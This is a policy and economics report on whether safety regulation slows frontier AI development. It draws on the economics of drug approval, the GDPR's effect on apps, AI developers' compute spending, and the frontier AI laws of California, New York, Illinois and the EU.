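# Does safety regulation slow frontier AI progress? Evidence from other regulated industries

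## How a rule can slow a technology, and how the effect is measured

Safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to limit the harm that products and industrial plants do to people and the environment. Such rules have covered medicines, chemicals, pesticides and power stations for decades, and since the 1970s economists have tried to measure how they affected innovation in those industries. The same question now arises for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. Opponents of AI rules commonly argue that they would slow progress. Supporters reply that the slowdown would be small, or that they want some slowdown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that companies and governments slow frontier development together. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he supported pacing,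 while other tech leaders objected to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*.

*Regulation and Innovation* (Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah, 2025), a review for the UK's innovation agency, found that existing studies mostly cover well-established sectors rather than emerging industries and look at one type of rule at a time.

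"Slow" can mean three things. A rule can reduce the number of new products that reach the market. It can reduce the number of firms that develop them, even if the remaining firms launch as many products as before. Or it can change what researchers work on while total effort stays about the same. For example, a ban on one pesticide ends work on that compound and makes its substitutes more valuable, so laboratories may switch to other compounds while the number of new pesticides hardly changes. People who worry about dangerous AI capabilities and people who worry about small AI start-ups both talk about regulation slowing the industry, but they need different measures of it.

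### Five kinds of rule

Premarket approval means that a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews trial results before a company can sell a new drug.

A performance standard sets a required result and lets firms choose how to reach it. California set one for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, but regulators had to scale it back when carmakers could not comply at a reasonable cost, according to ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018). The report also describes the US requirement that power companies clean their smokestack gases with devices called scrubbers. The industry predicted bankruptcies, but engineers then made scrubbers fairly cheap.

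Disclosure duties leave the product alone and oblige the firm to publish something about it, as with the nutrition label on packaged food. Under liability law nobody has to check the product in advance, but a firm whose product injures someone pays damages afterwards; a carmaker that sells faulty brakes is the standard case. Finally there are bans, such as the 1972 US ban on nearly all uses of the insecticide DDT. (Real laws often mix several of these.)

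### The investment condition

A firm starts a project if it expects to earn more than it will spend. Slightly more exactly: the chance of approval times the discounted profit over the product's sales life must exceed the research cost plus the compliance cost. In symbols,

p × V > R + C

Here p is the chance of approval and R the research cost. C is the compliance cost, which is whatever the firm spends on tests, paperwork, staff and design changes because a rule requires them. V is the profit over the sales life, the time a product earns money before its patent ends or a better product replaces it. The firm discounts that profit, because a dollar in ten years is worth less than a dollar today. If sales begin after d years and last L years, with profit π_t in year t of sales and a discount rate r, then

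V = Σ (t = 1 to L) π_t / (1 + r)^(d + t)

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, bases its model of drug development on a condition of this kind. *CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams 2025) describes a company that decides whether to proceed before each of three phases of human trials. It starts the last phase if the chance of success times discounted revenue exceeds the cost of that phase. Before each earlier phase, it compares the cost with the value of having the option to continue or quit later. The discount rate is 8.6 percent a year.

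Money already spent doesn't affect whether a firm should continue a project, so the effect of a rule depends heavily on when it arrives. If the product is nearly finished, the firm will give up only if the new cost exceeds almost all the profit it expects from sales. At the start of the project, a smaller cost is enough to stop it, because the firm still has to subtract research costs from that profit.

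Each kind of rule changes different terms. Premarket approval changes nearly all of them. The required trials add to C, the risk of refusal lowers p, and the regulator's review lengthens d. If the patent term runs during the review, L also shrinks. CBO (2025) estimated that adding nine months to FDA review would eventually reduce the number of new drugs by 2 percent, or about one a year, with the full effect arriving in the second decade. At 8.6 percent interest, a nine-month delay adds roughly 6 percent to a drug's cost by the time it reaches the market, so on these figures a 6 percent rise in cost reduces the number of new drugs by about 2 percent.

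A performance standard adds to C by forcing a redesign, and it lowers profit, π, if buyers like the redesigned product less. A disclosure duty usually adds little to C, and its effect on profit depends on what buyers learn. A ban eliminates profit from the products it covers and raises profit from their substitutes. Liability subtracts expected damages from profit, but it can also attract customers. *Taxonomy of Regulatory Types and Their Impacts on Innovation* (McEntaggart, Etienne and colleagues, 2020), a study for the UK government, found arguments in the literature that liability may drive firms back to tried and tested designs, and that it may make buyers more willing to try a new product because the law protects them if it fails.

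The condition assumes that a profitable project finds funding. McEntaggart and colleagues treat funding as a separate channel, since money spent on compliance can't go to research, and a firm that has trouble borrowing may drop a project that would have been profitable. This is one reason to ask who funds AI development, since so much of the money comes from outside investors. The condition also treats C as pure loss, when part of it may be research. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah distinguish "compliance innovation", in which firms invent something to meet a broad requirement, as with the cheap scrubbers, from "circumventive innovation", in which they invent a way around a narrow one.

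A rule can both encourage and discourage innovation, so theory alone cannot determine its net effect. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, therefore rejects both deregulation as a general remedy and the assumption that regulation inherently drives innovation.

### Ten projects and one new cost

Suppose ten projects have expected values, net of research cost, of 1 million dollars, 2 million, and so on up to 10 million, for a total of 55 million. A new rule then adds a compliance cost of 2.5 million to each.

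The projects worth 1 and 2 million are no longer profitable, so the firms drop them. These are a fifth of the projects but account for only 3 million of the 55 million total value, or about 5 percent. The firms go ahead with the other eight, pay a total of 20 million in compliance costs, and keep 32 million of those projects' original 52 million in value.

So "20 percent fewer products" and "5 percent of the value lost" are both correct descriptions of the same event. The largest sum in the example, the 20 million that the survivors pay, does not show up in a product count at all. (Whether the public gets anything for the 20 million is a question about benefits.)

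The number of projects a rule ends also depends on how many lie near the margin, where expected profit only just covers cost. The same rule would have ended all ten projects if each had been worth 2 million, and none if each had been worth 5 million. CBO found something similar on a realistic scale with the original version of the drug model. When it cut the expected returns of the top-earning fifth of drugs by 15 to 25 percent, the number of new drugs fell by an average of only 0.5 percent a year at first. Most best-selling drugs are far from the margin. But CBO put the reduction at 8 percent by the third decade, because companies start fewer candidates and it takes years for that to reduce the number of drugs reaching the market.

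The ten-project example assumes that firms know which projects are the poor ones. If their forecasts are no better than chance and they act on them anyway, the two projects they drop are worth as much as any other two, on average 11 million instead of 3.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies how the European Union's privacy law affected the market for phone apps. The GDPR, in force since May 2018, raised developers' costs and restricted their use of personal data for advertising. If developers can predict which apps will succeed, such a law should mainly prevent unsuccessful ones. After the law took effect, the number of new apps in Google's store fell by 47 percent, and the number that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much. The missing apps therefore seem to have included a good share of future successes.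 How far this applies to another industry depends on how well its firms can predict which products will succeed before they spend the money.

### Research designs

The app study compares the same market before and after a law. This is the simplest design but the easiest to get wrong, because the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. Studies of the 1962 US drug law face this problem, and so does the app study. Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR both the fall in new apps and the exit of about a third of the apps already in Google's store. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated apps from its store at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, well before the law took effect. Apple's store, which European users also rely on, lost only a few percent of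 its apps around the same date.

That makes the figure for exits much less reliable. The figure for new apps is more reliable, because new arrivals also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven reported building an app and then deciding not to launch it. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain, though, because the law covers anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, which left almost no unaffected apps for comparison.

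A second approach compares countries with strict and lax rules. Several international bodies publish indices of how heavily each country regulates, and researchers can easily compare these with national figures for research or patents. But strict and lax countries differ in many other ways. Causation may also run in the opposite direction, if countries with innovative industries are less inclined to adopt strict rules.

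*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) avoids this problem by studying firms in one country. French labour law becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees, when it must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. If these duties discourage innovation, the effect should be strongest in firms just under the threshold, because growing would make them subject to the extra duties. As expected, the share of firms that innovated was lower just under the threshold, and when export demand rose, firms of that size responded with less innovation than others did.

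Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the rules reduce French innovation by about 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. That estimate depends on the model, whereas the dip at the threshold was observed in the data. The loss was also confined to patents for incremental improvements. Their explanation is that a firm that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants to grow well beyond it, so it attempts a major innovation. These are labour rules, not safety rules, but the method works for any rule that starts to apply at a certain size.

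When a rule covers some firms or products but not similar ones, economists can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the regulated group. If new products fall from 100 to 70 a year in the regulated group and from 100 to 90 in the comparison group, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 products a year, because the regulated group would presumably have lost 10 without the rule. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular design of its kind.

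Difference-in-differences needs three assumptions, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists as parallel trends, no anticipation and no spillover. Parallel trends means that without the rule, the regulated and unregulated groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this, so they can only check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in the years before the rule.

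Firms may react to a safety rule before it takes effect, because governments announce these rules long in advance. The EU passed the GDPR two years before it took effect, and the number of new apps was already falling by the time it did. A before-and-after comparison will underestimate the effect if firms cut back early, because the "before" figure already includes some of the decline, and overestimate it if they rush products out ahead of the deadline.

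Spillovers are a worse problem for estimating a rule's effect on total research. If each group starts with 100 projects and a rule leads firms to move ten from regulated products to unregulated ones, the regulated group falls to 90 and the comparison group rises to 110. Difference-in-differences then gives a loss of 20, although the regulated group lost 10 and the total did not change. Spillovers can also hide an effect. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) describes a new Beijing subway line that seems to have indirectly benefited workers whose own commutes stayed the same. Because the comparison group improved too, the estimate understated the line's effect.

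### Patents and product counts

All of these designs need a measure of innovation, and they usually use patent counts. Patents are public and plentiful, but they cover rather few inventions. *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?* (Clancy) reviews studies that start from a list of inventions, such as the entries in prize competitions, and look for matching patents. These studies generally find patents for 10 to 30 percent of the inventions. The true share is probably higher, since some matches go unnoticed, but Clancy is fairly confident that inventors patent less than half of what they invent. Patent totals also change for reasons unrelated to invention. *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (Griliches 1990) traced the decline in US patent grants in the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office.

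Patent counts track innovation better in some industries than in others. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) uses a large survey of US businesses from 2008 to 2015. About 53 percent of life-science firms rated patents as at least somewhat important, compared with 15 percent of information technology firms. In both groups, more firms valued trade secrets than patents. Patent counts may therefore be a reasonable measure of innovation in drugs but a poor one in software, including AI.

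Counting products avoids the patent problem but treats minor and major products alike. The usual measure for drugs is the new chemical entity, a drug whose active molecule no company has marketed before. In that count, the fifth similar blood-pressure pill counts as much as the first treatment for a fatal disease. App totals include large numbers of near-copies. Researchers can weight products by how many people use them, or patents by how often later patents cite them. This helps, but data on use and citations take years to accumulate. A count of AI model releases would have the same weakness, and it would also miss any stronger model that a developer trains and uses inside the company without releasing it.

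## What frontier AI costs to develop and what safety rules now require

Frontier AI developers spend so much on research that the cost of ordinary regulatory paperwork is tiny by comparison. But they earn most of a model's revenue within months of releasing it, so a rule that delays release could cost them far more than one that requires reports.

### Where the money goes

The best public figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure. Compute means processing power, which includes the chips and the data centres they run in. The operating loss was $693 million, so total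 operating costs were about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up a little over half.

The other $8 billion went on everything else, including staff. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the same six months. That figure excludes employee share awards, which are part of staff pay, and some other non-cash charges. Together, the excluded items work out at about $2.3 billion.

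Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill went to serving customers, and most of the rest to research and development. Running the models for customers therefore cost under $3 billion, while customers paid $16 billion. Like a pill, an AI model is expensive to develop but cheap to supply to one more customer. Parekh (2026) calculated in *AI*, a newsletter article about the filing, that Anthropic's compute spending fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026.

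OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users.

People who talk about the cost of training a model usually mean the final training run, which produces the named version. Developers use most of their research compute for other work, including smaller-scale experiments, generating artificial training data, and training models that they never release. Epoch AI estimated this split for OpenAI in 2024, using reports of the company's total compute spending and an estimate of what the final runs of OpenAI's released models cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*,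 repeated the exercise for two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Final runs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
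| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

The totals for the two Chinese firms come from their own accounts, but the shares spent on final training runs are rough estimates. About 40 percent of MiniMax's training figure is a guess at the cost of a single video model, and without its video models the company's share drops to around 12 percent. Still, the estimates would have to be very wrong for final runs to make up most of any of these budgets. This matters because most AI safety laws apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. Only the model's own training counts towards the threshold, so the experiments that take most of the money are left out.

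Frontier developers have also promised to buy a great deal of compute in future. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds up Anthropic's commitments to between $542 billion and $567 billion. Tully gets $630 billion and Parekh about $800 billion, apparently because they count different contracts. By Tully's count 70 percent of the total is non-cancellable, which means that Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the capacity. If a rule stopped the company from training new models for three months, it would still owe the rent. (It could use the idle chips to serve customers, if it had enough of them.)

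Outside investors supply most of the cash behind these promises. According to Parekh, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while financing brought in $110.8 billion. The company held $131.7 billion at the end of June. A developer with that much money won't drop a profitable project because it can't pay lawyers. But a rule could still reduce its research by making investors expect less profit from the next model and therefore put less money into it.

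### Few firms, quick copying and short-lived models

Epoch AI's survey of compute use covers five leading developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures are uncertain, and Epoch AI thinks Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. With so few firms, a rule that delays one of them affects a large part of frontier research, though deterring a hundred start-ups may hardly affect it. Economists also can't repeat for frontier AI their analysis of French firms near the 50-employee threshold, because there are too few developers on either side of any threshold.

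Denain and Wu point out that if most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can catch up with the leaders without paying most of that cost. One way to learn it is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose. MiniMax spent a relatively high share of its budget on final training runs, which fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments. Z.ai's share doesn't fit it, and Denain and Wu regard three companies as too few to settle the question.

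Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. A developer therefore has perhaps a year to earn back its research cost before a similar model is free to download. A rule that slows the leading developers also affects firms it doesn't cover, because they have less to copy.

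The sales life of a model is shorter still. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. Many of those customers moved from an older Claude model and would have kept using it if the new one had been delayed, so a six-month delay would not eliminate 80 percent of revenue. What customers would do during a delay depends on the competition. Suppose a new model normally sells for six months before a rival's better one replaces it. If a regulator delays only this model by three months, the developer loses half of its sales period. If the regulator delays everyone's models by three months, the rival's replacement also arrives three months late, and the developer still has six months of sales.

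Developers also use models internally before selling them, and can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A drug company, by contrast, earns nothing from a drug that is waiting for approval. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the core of its business plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't.

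Safety rules can restrict release or development, and the difference matters a great deal. A release restriction limits selling or deploying a finished model, while a development restriction limits training a model or using it for research inside the company. A strict release restriction could reduce a developer's income while its research continued, at least for as long as investors were willing to fund it.

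Finally, developers keep changing what they sell. In explaining why Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, Mowshowitz mentions that people disliked three versions of its Opus model (4.7, 4.8 and 5). A drug contains the same molecule for as long as it is sold, so a regulator can examine it once. An AI regulator has to decide which updates count as a new product. If every small update counts, the developer is nearly always waiting for a review, but if only major updates count, a series of small ones may add up to a quite different model that nobody has examined.

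### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three American states have passed safety laws specifically for frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as versions of one template. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

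California's law, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

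SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They don't need permission to use those models, so the rule requires disclosure but doesn't limit development.

The revenue line shows how quickly a company can outgrow a legal category. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, which would have put it below the line, and $4.6 billion in 2025. (Both figures are from Parekh.)

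New York's law began as a stricter bill. The version legislators debated in 2025 covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. According to a Lawfare article from the time, it required them to publish a safety protocol and to have "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters that kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued a developer over either duty. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, objected that the bill would turn a technical challenge into a bureaucratic burden. He argued that the danger of chemical or biological weapons comes from the availability of the materials, so regulating the AI model targets the wrong thing.

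The amended law follows California's model. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Developers must comply from January 2027.

Illinois added a requirement that the leading developers undergo an independent audit every year, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. The Illinois auditors check whether a company complies with its own published framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with modest commitments can pass.

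None of the three laws requires a state official to approve a model before its release. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to the rules for selling shares, under which the company has to disclose the risks but the state doesn't judge whether the shares are a good buy.

Only three states have such laws, but the duties probably reach much further. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, which would make the Illinois audit requirement close to a national rule. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI out of concern for its effect on development. CSIS still sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

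### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

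The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies. A signatory writes a safety framework, much as developers do in California, and sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk by the time the model goes on sale. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure and within fifteen days at most for other kinds.

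The EU's penalties are much larger than the American ones. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. The maximum Californian penalty for one violation is what Anthropic took in every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. (Bad publicity, or a developer's fear of stricter laws, may well matter more than either.)

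The EU doesn't require approval before a model is released, but the Commission can later demand that the developer restrict or withdraw it.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That category covers particular uses, such as screening job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have duties under the Act whether or not anyone uses their models that way.

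### The thresholds and duties in dollars

A threshold of 10^26 operations means little until someone puts a price on it. Denain and Wu convert computation into money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed of the chip × share of peak speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

These cost estimates assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. They also assume that a developer gets 15 to 35 percent of that speed in the main stage of training and pays $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for each chip. At 25 percent and $2, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $225 million. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost is between $120 million and about $560 million. A run at the EU threshold costs a tenth as much, or $12 million to $56 million.

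On these assumptions, MiniMax and Z.ai were both far below the American threshold. Each spent around $30 million on final runs for all its models combined, which is enough for one large model to reach the EU threshold, but probably not for several.

Chips get cheaper, so smaller firms will eventually cross a fixed threshold. A threshold can also miss models it should cover. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than the earlier GPT-4.5 (Epoch AI, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*), although OpenAI probably spent more on developing it once experiments are included. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, called thresholds imperfect but necessary. It recommended that lawmakers be able to replace the measure as well as change the number.

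For a developer that the rules cover, most of the compliance cost is fixed, meaning it doesn't grow with sales, because writing a framework and a report takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one. If a developer employed 50 people on compliance at $300,000 each and paid outside auditors and testers another $5 million, it would spend $20 million a year. These figures are only illustrative, and probably high for duties that consist mainly of producing documents.

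| Developer | Compute spending in a year | $20 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | 0.04% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 doubled | $17.9 billion | 0.1% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 9% |
| MiniMax, Oct 2024 – Sept 2025 | $141 million | 14% |

(The figures for the two Chinese firms are for research compute alone, so the true gap is a little smaller than it looks.)

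If the real cost were ten times higher, it would still be only about 1 percent of what Anthropic spends on compute, but more than MiniMax spent on research compute in a year. This is the usual argument that regulation protects large firms, and the arithmetic is sound. But the American laws mostly avoid the problem, because a firm of MiniMax's size can't afford a model above the threshold. The concern is greater for firms just large enough to cross it. By the formula above, a developer that trains one such model for $225 million, and spends a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs, has a budget of about $2.25 billion. A cost of $20 million would be 0.9 percent of that budget.

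So the existing duties are very unlikely to make a frontier project unprofitable, but a delay could cost far more than compliance. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $3.9 billion a month. If holding back a new model for one month cost the company a tenth of that month's sales, it would lose about $390 million, nearly twenty times the compliance budget in the example.

### Proposals for approval before release

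Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes premarket approval, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. If a model presented unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

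A government agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations to do it. Amodei would also require developers to protect their models against theft and to report serious incidents promptly. The government's power would cover only the four listed risks, with protections against political favouritism.

This would change a developer's investment condition much more than current laws do, because it would add a wait and a chance of refusal. Even after release, expected revenue would depend on the government not reversing its decision.

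The proposal mainly restricts release. Testing whether a model can automate research would show a regulator how useful it is inside the company, but the power Amodei describes is over deployment. The statute's definition of "deployment" would determine whether a developer could still use a model that failed the tests for its own research. That may be the most important definition in the law for the pace of frontier research.

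Amodei once thought binding rules of this kind were premature. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and a law written then could easily have produced "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" while missing the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws first, including all three state laws. He changed his position after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier AI poses serious risks to cybersecurity. He welcomes a Trump administration executive order that gives the government a somewhat larger role, but wants to go further.

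Anthropic would be subject to its own proposal, which counts in the proposal's favour, but it could also pay for the tests more easily than almost any competitor. Neither fact settles whether the proposal is good, so it's better to look at how the testing would work.

Amodei's concern about drug regulators is also a good argument against his essay's own model for regulating AI. He worries that these regulators will be overwhelmed when AI produces many more drug candidates. A typical candidate already takes seven to eight years to get through the process, and he warns that without reform AI will "jam or overload this system". He worries more about the risks when it comes to AI itself, and more about slow regulators when it comes to the products of AI. But frontier models are also arriving faster, and their developers revise them every few months, so an agency that tested each version thoroughly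 could fall behind in the same way.

Allowing private testers would partly address delays, since several organisations can work at once and new ones can enter when there is a queue. But if developers choose their own tester, a tester that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The government inspections in Amodei's proposal would have to be good enough to detect lenient testing.

He also thinks aviation may not remain the right comparison. If the most powerful systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, he writes, governments may need more aggressive measures than testing before release.

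## The cost of proving a product safe: drugs and medical devices

Economists have studied premarket approval longest in the drug industry, where most of the debate is about a 1962 American law that required companies to prove more about a drug before selling it. The number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law passed, and economists have disagreed about how much of the decline it caused.

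### What the 1962 amendments added

The United States already had premarket approval for drugs. Under a 1938 act, a manufacturer had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days unless the agency objected. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977), companies could meanwhile give doctors unapproved drugs for "investigational" use, and the tests were effectively unsupervised.

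Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because she thought the testing was inadequate. But 1,200 American doctors had already received more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 who were reported to be pregnant. American women who took the tablets early in pregnancy had ten babies with birth defects.

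The 1962 amendments made three big changes. Companies now had to show through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked, in addition to showing that it was safe. Before testing a drug on people, they had to give the FDA their results from animals and a plan for the trials, and the agency could stop the trials. Finally, a drug could no longer go on sale just because the FDA hadn't objected within sixty days; the agency had to approve it first. The rule on human trials restricts development, because a company can't finish developing a drug without them. The other two changes restrict release.

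Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages to the FDA for a new product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958 and 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962. Its 1968 application for the anaesthetic ketamine ran to about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes. The contraceptive application dates from the same year as the amendments, so companies may have been testing more before the law required it.

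### Peltzman's forecast

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted an average of 42 new chemical entities a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

Peltzman used demand to forecast how many new drugs companies would have launched without the 1962 amendments. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes his method. He assumed that companies develop more drugs, after a delay, when the market for drugs grows. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs to measures of the market such as prescriptions filled outside hospitals and spending on doctors. He then projected this relationship past 1962. Companies launched far fewer drugs than he had forecast, and he attributed the whole shortfall to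 the amendments.

Peltzman's forecast includes no supply-side factors. If chemists had run out of easy discoveries in 1963, his estimate of the law's effect would have included the missing drugs. His figure therefore measures the effect of everything that changed after 1962 except demand.

The FDA objected that the decline in new drugs began before the 1962 amendments. Seidman points out that Peltzman knew this and had allowed for it, since he claimed that the relationship between demand and new drugs changed with the amendments. Peltzman couldn't as easily answer the objection that other things might have changed the relationship at the same time.

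Peltzman also estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because of weaker competition. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute reports that he compared the net cost to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions. He used what doctors prescribed as a measure of what a drug was worth. At a Senate hearing in 1973, Gaylord Nelson objected to this, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often but that most experts thought they should hardly use.

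Approval rules can also protect innovation if they keep out copies. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) studied what happened after the United States made generic drugs easier to approve in 2017. More manufacturers entered and prices fell. His model implies that this discourages innovation, although he finds that consumers gained more from the competition than they lost. So an approval rule's effect on innovation depends partly on whether imitators also have to get approval.

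### Were the missing drugs worth having?

The FDA first replied to its critics that the decline was only apparent. If the law was screening out useless drugs, as Congress intended, a fall in the total number of new drugs was no loss.

Peltzman used the judgments of hospitals, state assistance panels and the American Medical Association to examine whether companies had stopped launching only ineffective drugs after 1962. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) reports that at most about 10 percent of new drugs seemed to be ineffective before 1962, and that the experts' assessments suggested a similar share afterwards. Sales point the same way. Grabowski and his colleagues calculate that new chemical entities launched in 1957–61 made up 20 percent of prescription drug sales, and those launched in 1967–71 only 5.5 percent. If companies had stopped launching only ineffective drugs,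 the remaining drugs should each have had a larger share of the market, but they didn't.

The FDA had better evidence than its critics allowed. Between 1971 and 1974, its officials presented four lists counting the important new drugs of each year. Grabowski rightly complains that the lists disagree, with counts for 1959 ranging from 4 to 21. But all four show that the yearly average fell between 1951–62 and 1963–70, by 21 to 32 percent. The average for all new chemical entities fell by 62 percent, from 42 a year to 16. So the FDA was wrong to say that the supply of important drugs had stayed level, but it was probably right that minor drugs accounted for most of the decline. Using the 62 percent fall as a measure of lost medical progress therefore overstates the loss, whatever caused it.

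### Rival causes

FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that new drugs had become rarer because researchers had used up the existing science and were waiting for new breakthroughs. As evidence, he showed that the same had happened in England, France and West Germany, which didn't have the American law.

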